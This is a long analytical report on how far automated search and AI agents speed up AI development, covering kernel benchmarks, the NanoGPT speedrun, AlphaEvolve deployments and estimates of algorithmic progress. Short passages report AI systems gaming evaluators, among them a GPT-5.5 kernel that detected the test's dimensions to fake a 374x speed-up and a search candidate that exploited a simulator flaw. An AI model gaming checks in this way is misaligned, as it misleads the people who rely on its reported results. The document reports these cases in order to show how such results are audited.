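The tasks themselves also had weaknesses. One kind of task asked for the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. The average of *n* outputs is 1/*n* whatever the input, so a kernel can correctly return a constant without showing any skill at writing kernels. METR's filters removed tasks like this, along with tasks whose outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a mistake.

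*KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, made the tasks much larger. The original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, too short to separate the kernel's speed from the fixed time needed to launch it. The new one takes 6.97 milliseconds. *The FM Agent* (2025) ran a test on KernelBench's complete networks that tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel 128 times instead of 10. In a grant proposal on Manifund, the developer of another kernel benchmark describes publishing the full record of every run and auditing each result for signs that it exploited the evaluator before counting it. Several impressive results failed that audit.

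The most informative re-test is *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026), which made two changes to the standard test, one of them to the inputs. KernelBench drew its test numbers between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that detected the test's dimensions and returned its input, which registered as a 374x speed-up. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested every kernel on inputs that they had tripled, shrunk to a hundredth, or made negative.

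One such result can noticeably distort an average, even a geometric mean, which dampens extreme values. If 99 kernels exactly match PyTorch and one scores 374, the mean is

$$374^{1/100} \approx 1.06$$

so a single false result looks like a 6% gain across all hundred tasks.

The other change was to the baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips have a mode called TF32, which shortens numbers before multiplying them. It can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, with negligible loss of accuracy when running a trained network. A PyTorch user can switch it on with one line of code. KernelBench had left it off, so a generated kernel that only switched it on looked like a great improvement.

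With the new baseline and the extra inputs, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88. For sequences of operations, most of the drop came from the new baseline, which alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. For single operations, the extra inputs lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

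| Model, tested in May 2026 | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average speed relative to PyTorch | Tasks with a faster kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80 | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60 | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48 | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47 | 40.9% |

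Correctness has improved greatly since early 2025, when even the reasoning models got about half of the tasks wrong. Speed has improved less than the older protocol suggests. The kernels can still be useful when their average is below 1. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on more than half of the tasks, and a user could take those kernels and keep PyTorch's for the rest. METR counts results this way, which would put GPT-5.5's average above 1.

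Each model also had only five independent attempts per task, with no feedback, although feedback had produced much of the improvement in the two earlier studies. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the kernels with PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. They expect that comparison to be less favorable to the models on sequences and complete networks.

The remaining gains came mostly from fusing operations in tasks where moving data takes most of the time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the chip's fast units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels ran at 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on sequences of operations. The gains can require more memory, since 28% of its correct kernels in the main test had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

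For matrix multiplication, the stricter baseline is in effect expert code, because PyTorch uses cuBLAS, a library that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years. Attention would be a harder test. FlashAttention, the expert kernel whose second version METR's agents could not adapt, made attention two to four times as fast and greatly reduced its memory use. It appeared five years after the Transformer, and Ouyang and colleagues note that experts took another two years to move it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips. None of these benchmarks compares generated kernels with the best attention kernels for current NVIDIA chips, so a speed-up over ordinary PyTorch code can't show whether language models match the experts on attention.

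### The NanoGPT speedrun

A faster kernel shortens only its own part of a training run. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, times the whole program. Contestants train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest program holds the record. The model originally had 124 million weights. Contestants may change nearly everything, including the architecture, optimizer and kernels.

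The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a factor of 31. METR (2026) sorted the 77 records behind this drop by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from existing papers and libraries cut the time by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. Muon, the optimizer that did well in the re-tests of AdamW, was one of the inventions.

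Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a person. One of the systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but many recent human contributions were too. Nobody has published how much compute the systems used or how many of their attempts failed.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. An agent starts with one record's program and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

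$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{next}}}$$

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and an agent cuts it to 9.2, the agent recovers 40% of the improvement. Without hints, every agent averaged less than 20%. The best agent, based on o3-mini, recovered about 43% when it received pseudocode for the human solution and 46% when it also received a plain description and a short paper. In a harder version, this agent had to build each step on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

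Those models date from early 2025, and later ones have done only somewhat better. In July 2026, METR (2026) reported giving six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. After repeated timing, Claude Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting one, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had also seemed to make progress, but their apparent gains were random variation between runs.

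METR compared this with the cost of human work. It estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same gain. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Both are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labor that METR estimates has gone into the contest.

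These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price. If 1% costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks a better setup would reduce this. METR also notes that the study provides little evidence about people working with agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a news report on the study, notes that newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not tested.

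The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by the two strongest agents. He judged about 70% of their ideas acceptable, but those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data. He would have rejected changes that suited only this contest's target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time here but would be little use to anyone training a different model.

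### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups from a test that it repeats with every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

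Anthropic reports these results about its own models. If the starting code and the checks stayed the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved at this task. The human figure is weaker support for calling the result "superhuman", as Anthropic does, because it covers at most a day's work. Speedrun contestants reached a factor of 31 on their own starting program, though it took many people nearly two years.

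Anthropic warns that the factor depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and is not a speed-up of real training. In the speedrun, for example, the original program could be made 31 times faster, but Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% with a $10,000 budget when it started from record 78 on the same hardware.

The limit on how fast a chip can do arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the starting code uses 1% of what a chip can do. A 52-fold speed-up brings it to 52%. If a production run already uses 40%, even perfect code could make it only 2.5 times as fast, unless the model can be trained with less arithmetic.

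Improvements to one part of the program also shrink when they enter the whole. If a part takes a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 20% of each training step makes the whole step 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11, times as fast. Making the kernel 52 times as fast makes the step only about 1.24 times as fast.

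Large training runs also spend time on work that these tests omit or do only on a small scale. KernelBench and METR's kernel study used a single GPU and no training, so they did not measure communication between chips. The speedrun includes training, but its model is roughly a thousand times smaller than frontier models. Some of its techniques have still carried over to much larger models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, for example, have adopted Muon. METR expects that tricks that work only at small scale will probably not be used in larger runs.

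## Gains reported from systems in use

When a company deploys the result of a search, the new rule or kernel has to work on real machines with real data, and engineers can remove it if it causes trouble. This is a harder test than most benchmarks. Crude forms of evaluator exploitation are also unlikely to last, because a kernel that skips part of its calculation would soon damage the model that depends on it.

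Deployment records still have large gaps. Companies rarely publish failed searches, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. The baseline is usually whatever the company used before, which nobody else can re-test. The records also mostly omit staff time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is a partial exception. It describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal values. A single large run tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers first had to design an environment and do a small run, then work out why results on held-out data lagged behind the scores that the search had optimized. They also had to fix new computing bottlenecks in the larger run.

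Most of the figures below come from the companies that built the systems, and some of those companies sell them.

### AlphaEvolve at Google in 2025

The first production result that Novikov and colleagues reported concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half of its processors are idle. The idle capacity is then "stranded". AlphaEvolve evolved a short rule that gives each available machine a score, which Borg uses in choosing where to send a job:

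$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *c* and *m* are equal. The rule therefore favors machines where the job would take the same share of both free resources.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. One with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8, so Borg would prefer the first. On the second machine, two such jobs would take all the free processors and strand 64 gigabytes of memory.

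The search started from Google's existing rule and scored candidates in a simulator of the company's data centers. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best candidate on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results. By May 2025, it had been in production for more than a year, according to Novikov and colleagues' announcement.

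This is among the stronger records in this section because the baseline was a rule already used in production and the gain held up outside the simulator. The main omissions are a margin of error and a comparison with a simpler search over the same few terms. Mistakes are also fairly harmless, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine without room for it.

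The second result affects the training of Gemini. A kernel that multiplies large matrices splits them into blocks, called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and on the shapes of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real TPUs. The search used half of a collection of matrix shapes from users, and the other half was kept for the final test. The new rule, which Google uses in production, made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

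Correctness was easy to maintain, since the rule changes only how the kernel divides the work. The baseline was an expert's rule rather than plain PyTorch code. But engineers sometimes run a separate automatic search for the best tile size for every shape instead. Novikov and colleagues point out that such tuning interrupts research whenever a shape changes, but they don't report how fast the kernels it produces are. The white paper says days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while the announcement says they replaced weeks of engineering.

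### From a faster kernel to a total saving

By Amdahl's law, if a kernel takes a fraction *f* of a training run and becomes *s* times as fast, the run takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original time. The fraction of the total time saved, *R*, is therefore

$$R = 1 - \left[(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}\right] = f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The formula also works backwards, so the two figures for Gemini reveal roughly how much of the training time the kernel took:

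$$f = \frac{R}{1-1/s} = \frac{0.01}{1-1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

The kernel took about 5% of training time, or 4.3% if "23% faster" means that its running time fell by 23%. Rounding the saving to "1%" matters more, because the actual saving could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between about 3% and 8%.

If the kernel took 5.3% of training time, then even an infinitely fast version could also save no more than 5.3%. AlphaEvolve's rule saved a little under a fifth of that. Further large savings would have to come from other parts of the run.

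The same multiplication gives the saving for a whole company. If training Gemini used a fifth of Google's computing resources (an invented share), a 1% saving there would free 0.2% of the total. The scheduling rule, at 0.7%, would free more than three times as much, although it isn't specific to AI.

AlphaEvolve's largest percentage gain from 2025 is harder to convert into an overall saving. Novikov and colleagues reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel that runs a trained model on GPUs, and 15% for the code that prepares its inputs and outputs. The search edited instructions that a compiler had already optimized, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. If the kernel took 30% of the model's running time, the saving would be 0.3 × (1 − 1/1.325), or about 7%. Google has not published the kernel's real share of running time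 or said that it put this version into use.

AlphaDev's sorting routines, now in the C++ library of LLVM (a widely used collection of compilers and related tools), show the effect of *f* clearly. Mankowitz and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 70% for lists of five items but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The short routines take up only a small part of the time needed to sort a long list. If they ran 1.7 times as fast and the whole sort became 1.7% faster, they had originally taken about 4% of the time.

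### The 2026 update and AlphaEvolve's general release

A May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues reports that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design and that one of its circuits went into the silicon of the next generation. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called the design counterintuitive and efficient, but the update gives no figures for power, area or speed. The earlier white paper described a TPU circuit from which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits. The standard chip-design software also identified those bits independently, so the final chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

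The update also lists a saving in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner writes new data to fresh files and later merges them, so it writes some data several times. The ratio of data written to data submitted is called write amplification. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging files and reduced this ratio by 20%, which would lower a ratio of 10 to 8. Merging rules that reduce writes often slow reads or use more storage space, and the update has no figures for either.

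Two other items look less impressive in light of the research papers behind them. The update says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, work that had taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory, and the replacement policy decides what to discard when it is full. That description matches *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a simulated processor. On recordings of 11 Google workloads, the processor ran 8.2% more instructions per clock cycle with the paper's best policy than with a standard one, compared with a 2.9% gain for the best earlier design. The search used short stretches of these workloads and the final test used longer stretches of the same ones, so performance on other workloads is uncertain.

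The simulator also lost data that a policy kept out of the cache, instead of sending it to main memory. An early candidate exploited this flaw and appeared to beat the best human-designed policy by 3–4% on another set of tests. Gupta and colleagues found the error, but they still needed people to check whether the final policies were practical to build in hardware.

The other item is a reduction of nearly 9% in the size of software. It appears to come from Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, who used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for inlining, the step in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Across more than ten production programs, the new rule made the files 8.79% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did. But Google already had a neural network for this job, and it achieved 8.52%. Compared with that network, the new rule saved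 only

$$1-\frac{100-8.79}{100-8.52}\approx 0.3\%$$

The new rule's main advantage over the network is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can read and compile without building a neural network into the compiler.

Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to all cloud customers in July 2026. Customers can run the evaluator on their own machines. The general release came with statements from 16 organizations (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

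Some customers reported much faster AI training. At Schrödinger, which makes simulation software for chemistry, AlphaEvolve made machine-learned force fields (models that predict the forces between atoms) roughly four times as fast to train and to run, according to Novikov and colleagues' update. At Klarna, a payments company, AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, doubling the training speed of one of the company's largest models and improving the model's quality. Klarna's speed-up applies to the whole training pipeline, so *f* is 1 and the saving is 50%. That is fifty times the relative saving on Gemini, but Google's engineers had probably left much less room for improvement than Klarna's. Nobody outside the companies involved has published a check of either result.

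Other customers reported gains that have little to do with AI development. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% and saves more than 15,000 kilometers of travel a year. JetBrains, which makes programming software, reported a performance gain of 15–20%. Its director of engineering said that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

The customer statements cover both deployments and early trials. Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, cut running time by over 90%, but this was on benchmark datasets. The chipmaker Infineon called its first experiments very positive but gave no figure. Nobody has published how many early customers got nothing useful, and a product launch is unlikely to include that information.

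Sorting AlphaEvolve's main results by use shows how few of them have a documented effect on AI development:

| Result | Reported status | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Tile-size rule for Gemini | In production | Training of AI models |
| Klarna's training pipeline | Training speed doubled | Training of one company's models |
| Schrödinger's force fields | Roughly four times as fast | Training and running models of molecules |
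| TPU circuit | In the next generation of chips | Training and running AI models |
| FlashAttention code | Tested, no deployment reported | Running AI models |
| Scheduling rule | In production | All of Google's computing, AI included |
| Spanner's merging rules | Write amplification down 20% | Databases |
| Cache policies | Tested in a simulator | Processors in general |
| Inlining rule | Tested on production programs | Size of software |
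| Warehouse routes | Travel savings reported | Logistics |

The tile-size rule comes closest to a feedback loop, because Gemini models helped find a rule that speeds up the training of later Gemini models. The loop is weak so far. If ten successive generations each cut training time by another 1%, training would still take about 90% of the original time (0.99¹⁰), a reduction that is small compared with the yearly gains from algorithmic progress.

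### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta's recommendation models, which choose the advertisements people see, run on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on Meta's own MTIA chips. A kernel written for one type of chip generally needs rewriting for another, which takes an expert two to eight weeks. *KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve team, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to automate this rewriting. The system searches over versions of a kernel, using test results, timing data and a store of notes about each chip. The notes are especially useful for MTIA, since language models have been trained on little or no public code for it.

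According to its developers, KernelEvolve cut development time from weeks to hours and made production code up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. That speedup applies to single kernels, and speeding up a kernel that takes 2% of a model's running time can save at most 2% of that time. PyTorch's versions of uncommon operations may also have had little tuning, which would make the speedup look larger. KernelEvolve passed all 250 KernelBench tasks, but later work found that the benchmark's standard test has weak checks.

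Even a kernel of average speed can be valuable because it can let the whole model run in one place, which is one of the main benefits and isn't measured by the speed-up. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if one of them has no kernel for a new chip, the data preparation may have to run on separate servers. For one model, the extra network traffic added 10–20 milliseconds to a response that has to arrive in under 100 milliseconds.

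These kernels make Meta's ad-ranking models cheaper to run and let the company adopt new chips sooner. Both gains could help AI development, but only indirectly.

### YouTube's self-evolving recommendation system

The best-controlled evidence from a system in use concerns small changes to YouTube's recommendations. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that run mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first proposes changes to the optimizer, architecture or reward (the quantity the recommendation model learns to predict), then trains the models and scores them on recorded data. The second picks the most promising models for live tests on part of YouTube's traffic. Engineers suggest the initial idea and review the results at the end.

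Live tests compare users who get the new model with users who get the old one over the same period, so most outside influences affect both groups equally. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Effect on a YouTube-wide measure | Effect on a measure for one part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
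| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated layers | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined gates | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuned reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Such small effects can matter on a site with billions of users. Wang and colleagues report that the agents' average gain on the YouTube-wide measure was larger than the gains from 64% of the manual launches in the previous six months. In two weeks, the system also tuned four reward settings that people had failed to improve over several months. The eightfold increase in training speed is more relevant to AI development because it lets the team test more models in the same time.

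Most of the changes to the model itself were standard techniques. The new optimizer was RMSprop, a relative of Adam that is more than a decade old. It replaced the even older Adagrad, which had stayed in place because tuning an alternative took too much work. The gated layers also resemble an existing design. The agents were useful here mainly because they tried things that engineers had not had time to try.

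The comparison with people doesn't hold computing resources equal. The agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, while people ran about one to ten. Language-model calls cost around $20,000 over six months, but each trained model took as much computation as before, and Wang and colleagues don't give the total cost of the extra training. The table also includes only changes the team chose to report. If 100 useless changes went through live tests, two or three would show a significant gain by chance, so some of the smaller effects may be overestimated unless the team remeasured them after selecting them.

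### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, also from Google, arranges the large blocks of a computer chip, such as memory units, before other software places the small parts and connects everything. A reinforcement learning agent places the blocks one at a time, and its reward is an estimate of the layout's quality based on wire length, component density and wiring congestion. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs. If the layouts are better than the alternatives, AlphaChip directly improves the hardware that trains AI models.

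The dispute is over that "if". The original preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared the method with layouts that a production team had refined over several weeks, with a program called RePlAce, and with simulated annealing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement. It also accepts some changes that raise the cost by Δ, with probability

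$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

In simulated annealing, the temperature *T* falls during the search. A change that worsens a layout's score by 0.02 has a 37% chance of being accepted at *T* = 0.02 but only a 2% chance at *T* = 0.005. This lets the search escape from poor layouts early on and settle into a good one later. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, AlphaChip's developers reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones on all key measures, and that it got better results than annealing.

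A 2022 study inside Google and *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) both reached the opposite conclusion about annealing. AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chip blocks, 20 of them in the main *Nature* results. AlphaChip is supposed to improve with this experience, and the developers compared leaving it out to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They also objected that the critics had used too little computation, possibly stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technology.

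Cheng and colleagues revised their study to answer these objections. They started from the pre-trained weights Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended number of training rounds from 200 to 400, and added tests on newer 7-nanometer technology. They also improved their annealing program to run several searches at once and replace worse ones with better ones, much like population-based training. Annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip, with far less computing.

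The revised study largely addresses the objection about pre-training. Google's released weights may still be less suited to the critics' test chips than weights trained on similar designs. Cheng and colleagues also say that claims about AlphaChip's pre-training and its performance on larger chips still need confirmation. But as of November 2025, Google had not released all the code and data behind the *Nature* article, so nobody outside Google could repeat the original comparison. The public evidence therefore favors the critics on the quality of the method. Google's use of the layouts in TPUs shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't settle the dispute about annealing.

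## The share of AI progress that automated search explains

The importance of a 1% cut in Gemini's training time depends on how fast training methods improve anyway. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for growth in computing power, much as economists infer productivity from the growth that labor and capital don't explain.

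### Why the estimates differ

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of weights *N* and its amount of training text *D*, and added the year of publication, *Y*:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

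The constants *a* and *b* measure how much better a later model does with the same number of weights and the same amount of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so reductions in weights and text multiply. If better methods halved the weights needed every 24 months and the text needed every 12 months, they would halve the compute needed every 8 months.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to an estimated trend with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Extrapolating the trend over 2014–2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data shows a gain that large. Computing power and algorithms also improved together over this period, so it is hard to separate their contributions.

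The share of progress credited to algorithms also depends on the performance target. A well-known estimate is that matching a 2012 image-recognition network took 44 times less compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early designs could reach it with more compute. With a very hard target, early designs might never reach it, and algorithms would seem to explain almost all the progress.

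Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss on text with a general capability score. They fitted one score for each of 179 models and one difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks, which puts models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. They then related the score *C* to training compute *F*:

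$$C = k\log F + b, \qquad \text{yearly fall in compute} = e^{\Delta b/k}$$

Here *k* measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. With *k* = 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

This figure is very uncertain because *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 a year and the LLaMA 3.1 models a factor of 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50. An estimate of 6 is consistent with the earlier 3 because it falls inside the earlier interval. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after the main training run, such as training models to reason step by step. The 2024 estimate leaves these improvements out.

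The highest estimates are for catch-up, the fall in compute needed to match what another model has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracks the most compute-efficient models over time and estimates that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Some of that fall may not be real progress, because later models may have seen more benchmark questions in training or been tuned more toward the tests.

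Better training data could account for much of what all these methods measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may even account for most of it, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. Almost none of the searches described so far chose the training data.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small networks with and without each change and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half of the compute, and all the changes they tested together reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

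Small gains also overlapped, so a list of savings measured one at a time can exaggerate their combined effect. Four improvements to the original Transformer would together have reduced compute by a factor of 3.55 if their separate effects had multiplied, but the measured factor was 1.33.

The missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the size of the networks. For both the Transformer and the older LSTM, the loss above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of compute, but the exponents differed: 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The factor *G* by which the LSTM needs more compute therefore grows with the compute *C* spent on the Transformer:

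$$G(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one.

These curves give a total gain of about 3,360 times when extended to the compute budgets of 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" correction, which showed that developers had been training models too large for the amount of text they used, contributes a further factor of 3.7. All other changes together contribute a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain.

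The largest experimental models had 29 million weights, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to a measured point. The claim that two changes dominate is less sensitive to that gap than the total is. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later estimated progress at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed.

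Automated search usually scores candidates on small models, so it could undervalue or discard a design whose advantage appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse at small scale but better at large scale.

### Who found the main changes

People, and not search programs, found the main changes behind current language models.

| Change | Estimated effect | Found by |
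|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 352 times less compute than an LSTM at 2023 scale, by extrapolation | Researchers at Google |
| Compute-optimal scaling (2022) | 3.7 times less compute at 2023 scale | Researchers at DeepMind, who fitted curves to many training runs |
| Mixture of experts (1991, in large language networks from 2017) | Up to about 2 times less compute | Academic researchers, then researchers at Google |
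| FlashAttention (2022) | Attention two to four times as fast | Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (language models from 2024) | Reasoning models worth about 10 times more pre-training compute | Researchers at several laboratories |

A mixture of experts saves computation by sending each token through only a few of a network's many blocks. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards a model for answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Gundlach and colleagues take the tenfold figure from other work. The drawback is that reasoning models take much more computation to use.

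Automated hyperparameter tuning probably helped people develop some of these methods, but the estimates don't isolate its contribution. AlphaEvolve later sped up a FlashAttention kernel, improving the implementation of an existing algorithm. People also developed Muon, one of the more successful recent optimizers.

### Two searched functions that survived

Some smaller parts of current models do come from automated search. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google searched for activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that a network applies between its larger calculations. Their best-known find was Swish:

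$$\mathrm{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Swish, an activation function found by automated search in 2017, returns nearly the input itself for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already described the function in 2016, and Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had proposed it for reinforcement learning earlier in 2017. Neither group used an automated search. The search drew attention to a good function that people would have had without it.

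Swish survives mainly inside SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer designed by hand in 2020. SwiGLU multiplies the input *x* by two weight matrices, *W* and *V*, and uses one result to control how much of the other gets through:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(xW)\odot(xV)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Among open models released in 2025, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 use SwiGLU, and OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a variant. Gundlach and colleagues list SwiGLU among the standard contemporary choices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose whether their leading 2026 models use it.

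Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.17 times for SwiGLU over GeLU, an older function. On the logarithmic scale, that is about 2% of their total gain of 3,360 times:

$$\frac{\ln 1.17}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx 0.019$$

Even this is too generous to the search, because Shazeer got about the same result with a human-designed function in the same gate.

Squared ReLU, from the Primer search, is more plausibly a product of automation. NVIDIA's 2025 models Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 Nano use it. It was also among the changes made to the NanoGPT speedrun by July 2025, according to an October 2025 post quoted by metacriticcapital in the investment newsletter *Recursive self-improvement*.

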